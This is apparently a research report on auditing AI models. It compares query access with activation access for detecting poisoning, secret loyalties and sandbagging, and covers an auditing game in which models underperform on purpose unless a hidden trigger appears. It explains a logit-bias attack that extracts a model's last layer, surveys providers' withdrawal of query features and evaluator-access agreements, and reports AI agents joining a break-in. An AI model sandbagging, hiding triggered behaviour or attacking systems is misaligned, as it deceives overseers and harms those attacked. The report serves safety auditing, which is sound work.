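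Token probabilities also compared well with activations in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for detecting whether someone has poisoned the training data for one of a model's tasks. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model, and ranks 141 candidate tasks by how suspicious they look. Across 108 poisoned models, this ranking identified the poisoned task more often than comparisons of the two models' activations did. Activations did very well only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. In a real audit, she would rarely have those or a closed model's base version, so even the method based on probabilities needs the developer's help.

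Knowing what to look for can matter more than the tools. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five query-based techniques on models that secretly favour one particular party. The techniques detected nothing, even when the auditors knew what condition set off the behaviour. Detection rose modestly once they also knew whom the model favoured. Each test used only 30 replies, so by the rule of three a detection rate of up to about 10% could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result supports the part of Casper and colleagues' argument that concerns documents and training data, since these might name the favoured party.

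### Models that imitate weakness

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by UK AISI and its partners, tested a harder case, in which the model's outputs look innocent. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to the activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. The only model it reported as fit for deployment, Cedar, was one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

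Log probabilities would probably not have exposed Cedar. The red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, including the probabilities the smaller model gives to every possible token. Without the trigger, Cedar looked from the outside like a weak model.

A deception probe trained on activations correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but it also raised false alarms, for example on a harmless model that the red team had trained to overuse double negatives. The blue team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it.

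Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on one of them where it mattered. Fine-tuning raised the team's estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But some harmless models also improved after the same training, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

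These scores come from one blue team and five models, too few to estimate a general success rate. The rules also favoured white-box methods, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection but not detectors that read activations. A dishonest developer could train against both.

### Why the results differ

The hidden-objective game appears to favour deep access and AuditBench appears to favour queries, but the two tests differed in more than access. The successful human teams in the game had the training data, which the AuditBench agent never saw. The agent was also limited to 25,000 tokens of its own writing, which left little room to interpret strange activations. Results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, success in AuditBench was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary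 chat by more than 2.1 points. That 29.1-point difference is larger than the best tool's overall gain of 22.5 points, so a game with a single planted objective is weak evidence about which access works in general.

Studies of bias also seem to conflict. Goyal and colleagues found that access to activations hardly improved the fairness estimate. By contrast, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a white-box method often found substantial bias where a black-box test found little. The method changes the activations linked to a concept, such as the applicant's gender in the hiring example, and measures the effect on the model's decision.

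The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An auditor can directly measure the fairness gap in a model's outputs on a given set of inputs. The steering method measures how strongly the model responds to a concept, which a poorly chosen set of inputs may fail to show. In the paper's own check, a different way of altering the prompts revealed the bias that the first black-box test had missed, so an auditor could also have found it with better queries.

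### When queries can replace access

Whether queries can replace deeper access depends mainly on whether the evidence is in the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to estimate an average of those outputs, such as a fairness gap, can get all the precision she needs from queries.

If the evidence appears in a model's outputs only after the right prompt, an auditor who sees only outputs depends on finding that prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) quantifies this. Suppose each test query has a probability ε of reaching the situation in which the model misbehaves. If the auditor sends m queries and m × ε is no more than about 1, she can't reliably establish how dangerous the model is, even if she uses each reply to choose the next query. With 10,000 queries and an ε of 1 in 100,000, m × ε is 0.1.

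A good hint raises ε and can help more than a large number of queries. It may come from training data, the developer's documents or activations. In AuditBench, the agent found that one version of a model was biased against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight when a tool that displays the concepts active inside the model pointed it towards AI governance. It succeeded in 15 using prefill with prompts from a helper model, so in that case the agent could get an even better hint through queries.

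If an honest model and a dishonest one give the same outputs, more queries through the same interface can't tell them apart. This happened with the bare predictions in the manipulation task, and it nearly happened with Cedar, whose trigger an outsider had almost no chance of guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also proves that a model's maker can lock unsafe behaviour behind a cryptographic trigger that no auditor with realistic computing power could find by querying. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest in such cases, but the auditor may still not need to hold the weights. A provider can offer fine-tuning through an interface, which would have been enough for the method that exposed Cedar. An independent source of the model's answers can also reveal manipulation.

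Goyal and colleagues' method could measure these trade-offs for a frontier model, but it requires every level of access. For a closed model, only the developer and any evaluators it grants that access can run it. Until one of them publishes results, auditors have to rely on trade-offs measured on open models, and these trade-offs vary widely between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, log probabilities and hidden layers together improved lie detection by 0.21 on Mistral but by only 0.08 on Gemma.

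## Which query features have providers withdrawn, and why?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each withdrawn query features that auditors use, often when launching a new model. For example, Anthropic's newest models don't accept prefill, which helped the AuditBench agent find hidden behaviour.

| Date | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Stops scoring text that the customer supplies |
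| 2024 | OpenAI, Google | Change their interfaces after researchers extract part of a model |
| October 2025 | Google | Log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 models disappear from the Gemini API |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefill |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 drops temperature and similar settings |
| By April 2026 | Google | Log probabilities for Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews disappear from Vertex AI |
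| August 2026 | Anthropic | New accounts can no longer edit earlier turns and keep the later reasoning |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra launches without log probabilities or a custom temperature |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The limit on edits covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 drops reasoning after edits to earlier turns |

OpenAI's first change may have hurt auditors the most. It stopped customers from combining log probabilities with echo, a setting that returned the customer's own text with the reply. Together, the two features gave the log probability of each token in that text, which auditors need to test for contaminated benchmarks and faintly memorised books. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites the change as an example of a security defence that keeps two features but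 forbids their combination.

Providers then withdrew most of the remaining controls from reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users compared which GPT-5 models returned log probabilities. Some models returned an error message that reasoning models don't support them. GPT-5.1 returned them with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the sampled token, but a request for two or more alternatives caused a server error. An auditor who gets this server error can't tell whether the provider has withdrawn the feature or the server has malfunctioned.

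One user in the thread also reported that OpenAI had earlier fixed top-p at 0.98 for these models. If so, an auditor could never have seen a reply that began with one of the least likely tokens, whose combined probability is at most 2%.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log probability settings whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, so they may still accept these settings in that mode. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released a week after GPT-6 Sol, always reasons.

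For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software now places the text of the "instructions" field after the conversation, according to *Using GPT-6.2*. An auditor who runs an old script on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol could mistake the effect of this new position for a difference between the models. Putting the instructions in a developer message at the start of the input avoids the problem.

Google introduced log probabilities on Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025). Three months later, users of the Gemini API, Google's other interface for developers, began to get errors when they requested log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models, though Vertex AI still returned them. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one user dates the change to 24 October, and another says they could find no announcement of it.

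By April 2026, users were reporting in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that Vertex AI had stopped returning log probabilities for the newest Gemini previews. J_Kvt later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision. A reply on Google's forum said that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities and that this was working as intended, but gave no reason. The exchange predates Gemini 4.

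Anthropic did not return log probabilities in 2023, so the features it has withdrawn are different ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026 according to Digital Applied, returns an error when a request uses prefill. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* lists structured outputs and system prompts as the replacements. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens).

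OpenRouter ignores sampling settings such as temperature for Opus 4.7 and returns no error (OpenRouter, 2026). An auditor who requests a temperature of 0 therefore gets ordinary sampled replies. Without an error message, she might blame the variation on rounding errors or wrongly report her results as measured at temperature 0.

### What the newest models accept

| Model | Not accepted | Still possible |
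|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Prefill, custom sampling settings, forced tool calls, switching reasoning off | Own system prompt and tools; edited history if the later reasoning is dropped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Custom temperature and top-p, log probabilities, switching reasoning off | Own instructions and tools; edited history without the later reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | Temperature, top-p and log probabilities while reasoning is on | Switching reasoning off, which may restore those settings |
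| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | Log probabilities | Log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, as of August 2026 |

The withdrawals mainly affect audits that measure probabilities. Auditors who build scenarios and judge the transcripts, as Petri does, can still do most of their work. Some withdrawn features also have adequate substitutes. For example, auditors could once force a Claude model to give its verdict through a tool call, which prevented evasive answers. Anthropic suggests using JSON outputs instead, which restrict the reply to a set format. A format that allows only Yes or No would be enough for the hiring audit.

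These withdrawals don't limit an auditor who can afford to run an open-weight model herself, because she controls the software. If she uses a commercial host, she can use only the features it supports, which often don't include log probabilities.

### What log probabilities gave away

Carlini and colleagues showed that log probabilities and logit bias together reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model turns a list of h numbers, the hidden state, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

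z = W · g

Here g is the hidden state, W is a matrix of weights and z is the list of logits. The model's width, h, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't vary independently of one another.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens might always give the third token a logit equal to the sum of the other two. If one prompt gives the logits (2, 1, 3) and another gives (0, 4, 4), every other prompt must give a combination of these two lists, such as their sum, (2, 5, 7). An outsider who collects lists until new ones are only combinations of earlier ones will count two independent lists. This count, called the rank, equals the model's width.

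The researchers first tried this on open models. With Pythia 1.4B, each new prompt added an independent list until the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width. Rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact combination of the others, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes.

Commercial interfaces returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, five in OpenAI's case. To see the rest, the researchers added a large logit bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside a reference token R. For each lifted token i, the two log probabilities y give the original gap between the logits:

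z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose a bias of 10 gives the lifted token a log probability of −0.05 and the reference token −3.05. The reference token's logit is then 3 lower than the lifted token's, so without the bias it would be 7 higher.

For a model with a width of 2,048, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 logits from each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. At four logits per query, the attack takes about a million queries. The queries were very short, so the attack was cheap.

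| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

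The attack exposed very little of each model. It recovers the matrix W only up to an unknown linear transformation. In the open model LLaMA 65B, W has about 262 million entries (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath and found no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. The width of W is a clue to a model's total size, which companies prefer to keep secret, so the leak was more a commercial problem than a safety one.

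Providers also did not need to withdraw log probabilities in response to the attack. Every version that the researchers used on a commercial interface needed logit bias, so a provider could instead remove logit bias, replace it with a list of banned tokens, or refuse queries that combine it with log probabilities. Withdrawing log probabilities alone is a weaker defence, because the researchers could still recover logits from logit bias and the sampled tokens, though their best method of this kind took about 15 times as many queries.

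OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack, but neither dropped log probabilities at that point, and Google added them to Vertex AI the following year. The removals of 2025 and 2026 must therefore have had some further cause.

### Distillation and edited conversations

Anthropic explains one of its restrictions in *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers. Its newer models return their reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with each new turn so that the model can build on its earlier work. Anthropic argues that editing the text before such a block is a common way to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Rivals can then train their own models on that reasoning, often using thousands of fake accounts to collect it. The resulting models may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards.

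The API now checks that each block is sent back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If anything differs, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts.

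*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) provides independent evidence for the threat. It describes researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but could no longer do so after reporting the problem. The restriction is also fairly narrow, since customers can still edit a conversation if they give up the reasoning that followed the edit.

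Anthropic concedes that such edits have legitimate uses. It lists shortening a long conversation, changing tools partway through and inserting reminders, but not auditing. It offers a replacement for the first two.

Much auditing is still possible. The check doesn't affect conversations that an auditor invented entirely, because they contain no reasoning blocks. Petri's rewinds should also work, because they leave everything before the remaining blocks unchanged.

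Losing the reasoning causes more trouble in controlled experiments on long conversations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one email early in an agent's task leads it to delete files at the end. In the original conversation, the model deletes them in 12% of runs. She removes the email, lets the API drop the later reasoning, and the rate falls to 5%. She can't attribute the whole difference to the email, because the model has also lost its reasoning. To separate the two effects, she can strip the same reasoning from the original conversation and run it again. If the rate there is 7%, the missing reasoning accounts for 5 points of the difference and the email for 2.

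Even this corrected result describes the model without its earlier reasoning, and ordinary customers rarely use it that way. The auditor could instead rerun the model from the point of the edit and let it write new reasoning. But the runs would then vary, so she would need more of them to detect the email's effect.

Two further limits make audits harder to reproduce. Anthropic's technical page *Preserved thinking* explains that reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. In any other account, the API drops the reasoning without an error. A regulator who replays an auditor's transcripts from an unlinked account may therefore get a different result and wrongly doubt the audit. Anthropic's reasons are again distillation, plus the private information that a shared transcript might contain. Anthropic could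 solve the problem for auditors by linking their accounts to the regulator's.

The other limit affects comparisons between models. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning, though Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's. If an auditor replayed a Fable 5.2 conversation to both models, only Fable 5.2 would see the reasoning in it. Here too, the auditor should remove the reasoning for both models.

GPT-6.2 has similar rules. It drops reasoning after edits to earlier turns, after certain switches of model and after a change of end user or organisation. OpenAI warns that this may make answers worse, and advises customers not to edit earlier turns so that they keep the reasoning and the discount for cached text. OpenAI mentions no security purpose, but it is probably also concerned about distillation, because the rules closely resemble Anthropic's and saving computation wouldn't explain why a change of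 organisation should matter.

### Product reasons and silence

Outsiders have to infer the reasons for the other withdrawals from the pattern of restrictions. OpenAI's rules on log probabilities and temperature depend on whether the model is reasoning, which suggests a product decision. If OpenAI mainly feared the theft of weights, it would have as much cause to block both when reasoning is off. This is weak evidence, however, because Sol and Luna are cheaper models and OpenAI has less to lose if someone extracts part of them.

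Providers may have withdrawn log probabilities and sampling controls from reasoning models for product reasons. A log probability means less when it depends on a reasoning trace that the customer can't see. Developers also presumably tune these models to work well at particular sampling settings, and customers who change those settings may get worse answers and complain.

Watermarking is another possible motive. Anthropic now puts a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, into text from some of its models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. So a company that wants to mark all its output has some reason to remove those settings, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason.

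Concern about distillation is a plausible reason for Google's withdrawal of log probabilities. Log probabilities show a rival how likely the model was to choose each alternative token, as well as which one it chose, so each query is more useful for training than text alone. But Google had advertised the feature only months earlier, and it has said so little about the removal that cost, reliability or a change of product strategy could explain it just as well.

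Prefill is an obvious security risk because it can bypass refusals. But in its migration guide for Fable 5.2, Anthropic only tells customers to use system prompts instead, without mentioning this risk.

Auditors need to know why a provider withdrew a feature because the reason determines what they can reasonably ask for. If the provider withdrew it to prevent theft, it could restore the feature for people it trusts. If the feature no longer works with a new model, restoring it would take engineering work and might give auditors little useful information. When a provider gives no reason, auditors can't judge whether its refusal to restore the feature is justified.

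Unannounced withdrawals also disrupt studies that are under way. A team that had used log probabilities to score half its prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash by 23 October 2025 could not have finished the next day through the same interface. Teams that depend on log probabilities should collect them early and keep the raw numbers.

### Restrictions on people

Providers also restrict who may use a model and for what. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. OpenAI runs approval programmes for its cybersecurity and biology models. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers, one for defensive work with general-purpose models and a separately approved one for tasks such as reproducing vulnerabilities and testing exploits. Customers may use them only in explicitly authorised engagements.

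GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, is open to approved organisations for internal research. An outside auditor who wants to publish findings about the model may not qualify.

Auditors who use ordinary accounts risk having their work mistaken for abuse, because they send jailbreak attempts, thousands of near-identical prompts and invented scenes of misconduct. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks agents' work for signs of misalignment and may stop a conversation for review. An auditor trying to provoke misalignment could therefore lose the run just as it appears.

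Using unannounced accounts protects an audit from manipulation, but it makes the provider more likely to suspect the auditor of distillation, since distillers also use fake accounts. These accounts may also have a different interface from others, depending on when they were opened. On Fable 5.1, the limit on edits applies to an account opened in September 2026 but not to one opened in July, so two auditors could run the same code and get different results. An audit report should state when the auditor opened the account.

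Until recently, if one user of a shared gateway broke Anthropic's rules, the company's response, including suspension, could affect the whole organisation. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a gateway's operator identify the customer behind each request so that a ban can apply to that customer alone. A university that gives many research groups access through one account could use these profiles to keep one group's tests from cutting off the rest, but Anthropic can then track each group's queries separately.

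Suspension may also make an auditor's evidence harder to check, because her colleagues might be unable to replay her transcripts as she recorded them. For several Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5, the API can omit reasoning blocks that came from an account no longer in good standing when someone sends them from another account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that terms of service written to deter misuse also deter good-faith safety research, because researchers fear lawsuits and account suspensions. The paper calls on developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as those for reporting flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body such as a university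 vet researchers, or by offering a transparent appeals process.

The second commitment matters more for most auditors, since a company can end an audit by closing an account, without going to court. The main objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Vetting by an outside body largely addresses this, but it is slow and favours people at established institutions. Anyone can appeal, but only after the audit has been interrupted, and providers now replace models so quickly that an auditor who wins after two months may find that the model has already been replaced.

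Changing the law may not help much. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from the ban on circumventing technical protections, concluding that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their platforms. Researchers' protection therefore depends largely on what each company is willing to promise.

### Could vetted auditors keep these features?

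The risks behind most of these withdrawals come from large numbers of anonymous customers, so they shrink when a provider knows who is asking. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for dangerous capabilities, since it gives verified organisations looser safeguards on Mythos 5.2. But those organisations face the same ban on prefill, lack of sampling controls and check on edited conversations as Fable 5.2's customers. If Anthropic trusts them with a more permissive cybersecurity model, it could surely let them write the first words of a reply.

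OpenAI's announcements of Daybreak and Rosalind also describe model access but mention no additional query settings. Private agreements may provide more, but an auditor who applies to these public programmes has no reason to expect log probabilities.

Anthropic could easily waive the check on edited conversations for auditors, because it already applies the check to only some accounts on Fable 5.1. An edited conversation could expose the hidden reasoning, so Anthropic could limit the exemption to a set number of conversations and keep a record of the edits.

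Providers would find it harder to safely restore auditors' ability to score their own text, because this ability reveals a model's width even without logit bias. An attacker could score different tokens, one at a time, as the continuation of the same prompt until she had enough logits, then repeat this with other prompts. She would need about 67 million scores for a model with a width of 8,192.

A memorisation test scores each passage after a different opening, so a provider could cap the number of continuations that an account may score after any one prompt. A cap of 100 would be far below the width of any large model and would hardly affect these tests. Bias audits that compare hundreds of adjectives after a single prompt would need a higher cap.

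Carlini and colleagues consider a similar cap on logit bias for the general public. They object that the provider would have to track all users' queries, which threatens privacy, and that attackers could spread their queries over many accounts. Both objections are much weaker when the users are a few dozen identified auditors.

The provider could also round the scores. Rounding each log probability to the nearest 0.1 would typically change the estimated probability of a 50-token passage by a factor of about 1.2. An error of that size hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the probability is nearer 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁵. Someone would need to test whether this rounding also hides the width.

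OpenAI has made an exception for researchers it trusted. It gave them permission to extract its models' last layers and helped check the results, and the researchers later deleted the data. But one of them worked at OpenAI and most of the others worked at Google DeepMind. An auditor without colleagues inside the company would need a published procedure to get the same permission.

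## What access do auditors get today?

Developers grant nearly all access beyond an ordinary paid account voluntarily, and they choose whom to admit, what to show them and for how long. The terms they publish deal mostly with premises, redactions and conflicts of interest, and much less with what the query interface accepts and returns. Several mention raw reasoning, but few mention log probabilities.

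### Early models and free credits

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent evaluators test early checkpoints (versions saved during training) before it deploys a model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. They received early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix problems, though customers learn more about the product they will use from tests of a launch candidate.

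The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not specify any query features. UK AISI's published test reports give more detail, showing that it has tested models with their safeguards off and read the reasoning of at least some models before release.

University researchers mostly get free credits rather than extra features. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give selected researchers credits for the ordinary API. A $1,000 grant would buy about 22,700 queries to Claude Fable 5.2, at 500 input and 1,000 output tokens each. That is enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 7,600 replies. But credits don't give researchers log probabilities or raw reasoning for this model, because the ordinary API doesn't offer them.

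### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

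Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. It is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

"Employee-like" access probably includes raw reasoning, log probabilities and unfiltered models, because the people who build and test models need them. But employees' permissions vary with their jobs, so it's unclear from the phrase which features METR can use. If METR reported finding no sign of a hidden behaviour, readers would still want to know whether it could get log probabilities for text it supplied or could only read samples.

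METR published its first findings under high access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of that report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this disagreement on an important point.

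According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

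For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a shorter exercise, METR had already obtained deep access from several companies. Each company provided its most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which unpublished information METR could disclose.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the first three, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce.

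| Evaluator | Subject | Access described | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
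| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | First phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Six weeks |

No public interface lets users sample from training checkpoints. Suppose METR finds that a model cheats in 1% of runs at one checkpoint and in 10% at the next. It can then search the training transcripts between the two for cases where the model earned a reward by cheating. An auditor with only the finished model would see the 10% rate but could not trace how it arose.

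Transluce's terms mention raw reasoning but not log probabilities, logit bias or filters. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models and request more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so its final report could be a useful record of which features evaluators need and developers withhold.

Transluce can publish results about OpenAI's released models, but not about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings.

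Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

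Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own use, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

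### Six days of investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August investigating July's break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

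OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misconduct.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed investigating both, while acknowledging that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

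The investigators couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so.

The auditors could therefore read the main model's stated reasons but not test them. With query access, they could have cut a transcript just before an agent joined the attack and had the model continue it 100 times. If it joined in 60 runs, but in only 15 of another 100 after they removed another agent's request for help, the request would have been an important cause. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but a copy that could write its next step without carrying it out would have been enough for this experiment and would have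 posed much less risk.

The team worked on the premises but still faced the problems that come with an ordinary interface. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, and the model's cybersecurity classifiers interfered until OpenAI provided access without them, a change METR calls crucial.

OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the average was 5 million, reading them all once would take 16 minutes at the highest limit. At a million tokens a minute, which OpenAI allows one tier of GPT-6 Astra customers, it would take four and a half days.

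OpenAI also controlled which transcripts the team saw. It first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how agents attacked, but not what share of agents stayed out of the attack. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the agents' message board. The team already had some of these.

The investigators checked this larger set for completeness by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because they had both the board's messages and the transcripts, they didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's description of its search. An auditor who receives only a single set of transcripts can't make this check.

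The team's dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol was a bigger weakness. There was too much text for the researchers to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to this model, which had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A model from another company could have provided a second opinion, though OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its models' raw reasoning.

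OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the raw reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR, which was unpaid, stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies. It didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

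### Standards for agreements

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to reduce that dependence. It calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation. Companies could redact findings only temporarily and only to protect certain critical interests. For their assessments, evaluators would get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

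The existing agreements meet only some of these conditions. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on its requests for access. The letter also opposes evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture may not meet this condition at Anthropic, because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

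The letter recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, as an example of suitable terms. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, which should make the pilot easier to compare with other evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
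|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

They also treat the time an evaluator gets as a separate aspect of access. The levels are a convenient shorthand, but they combine features that agreements often separate. Raw reasoning counts as black-box access in this scheme, so Transluce's published terms put its model access at the first level. But Transluce will also see internal tests, old transcripts and safety documents, which is far more than minimal information. An agreement that specified only a level would leave both sides to argue about individual features later.

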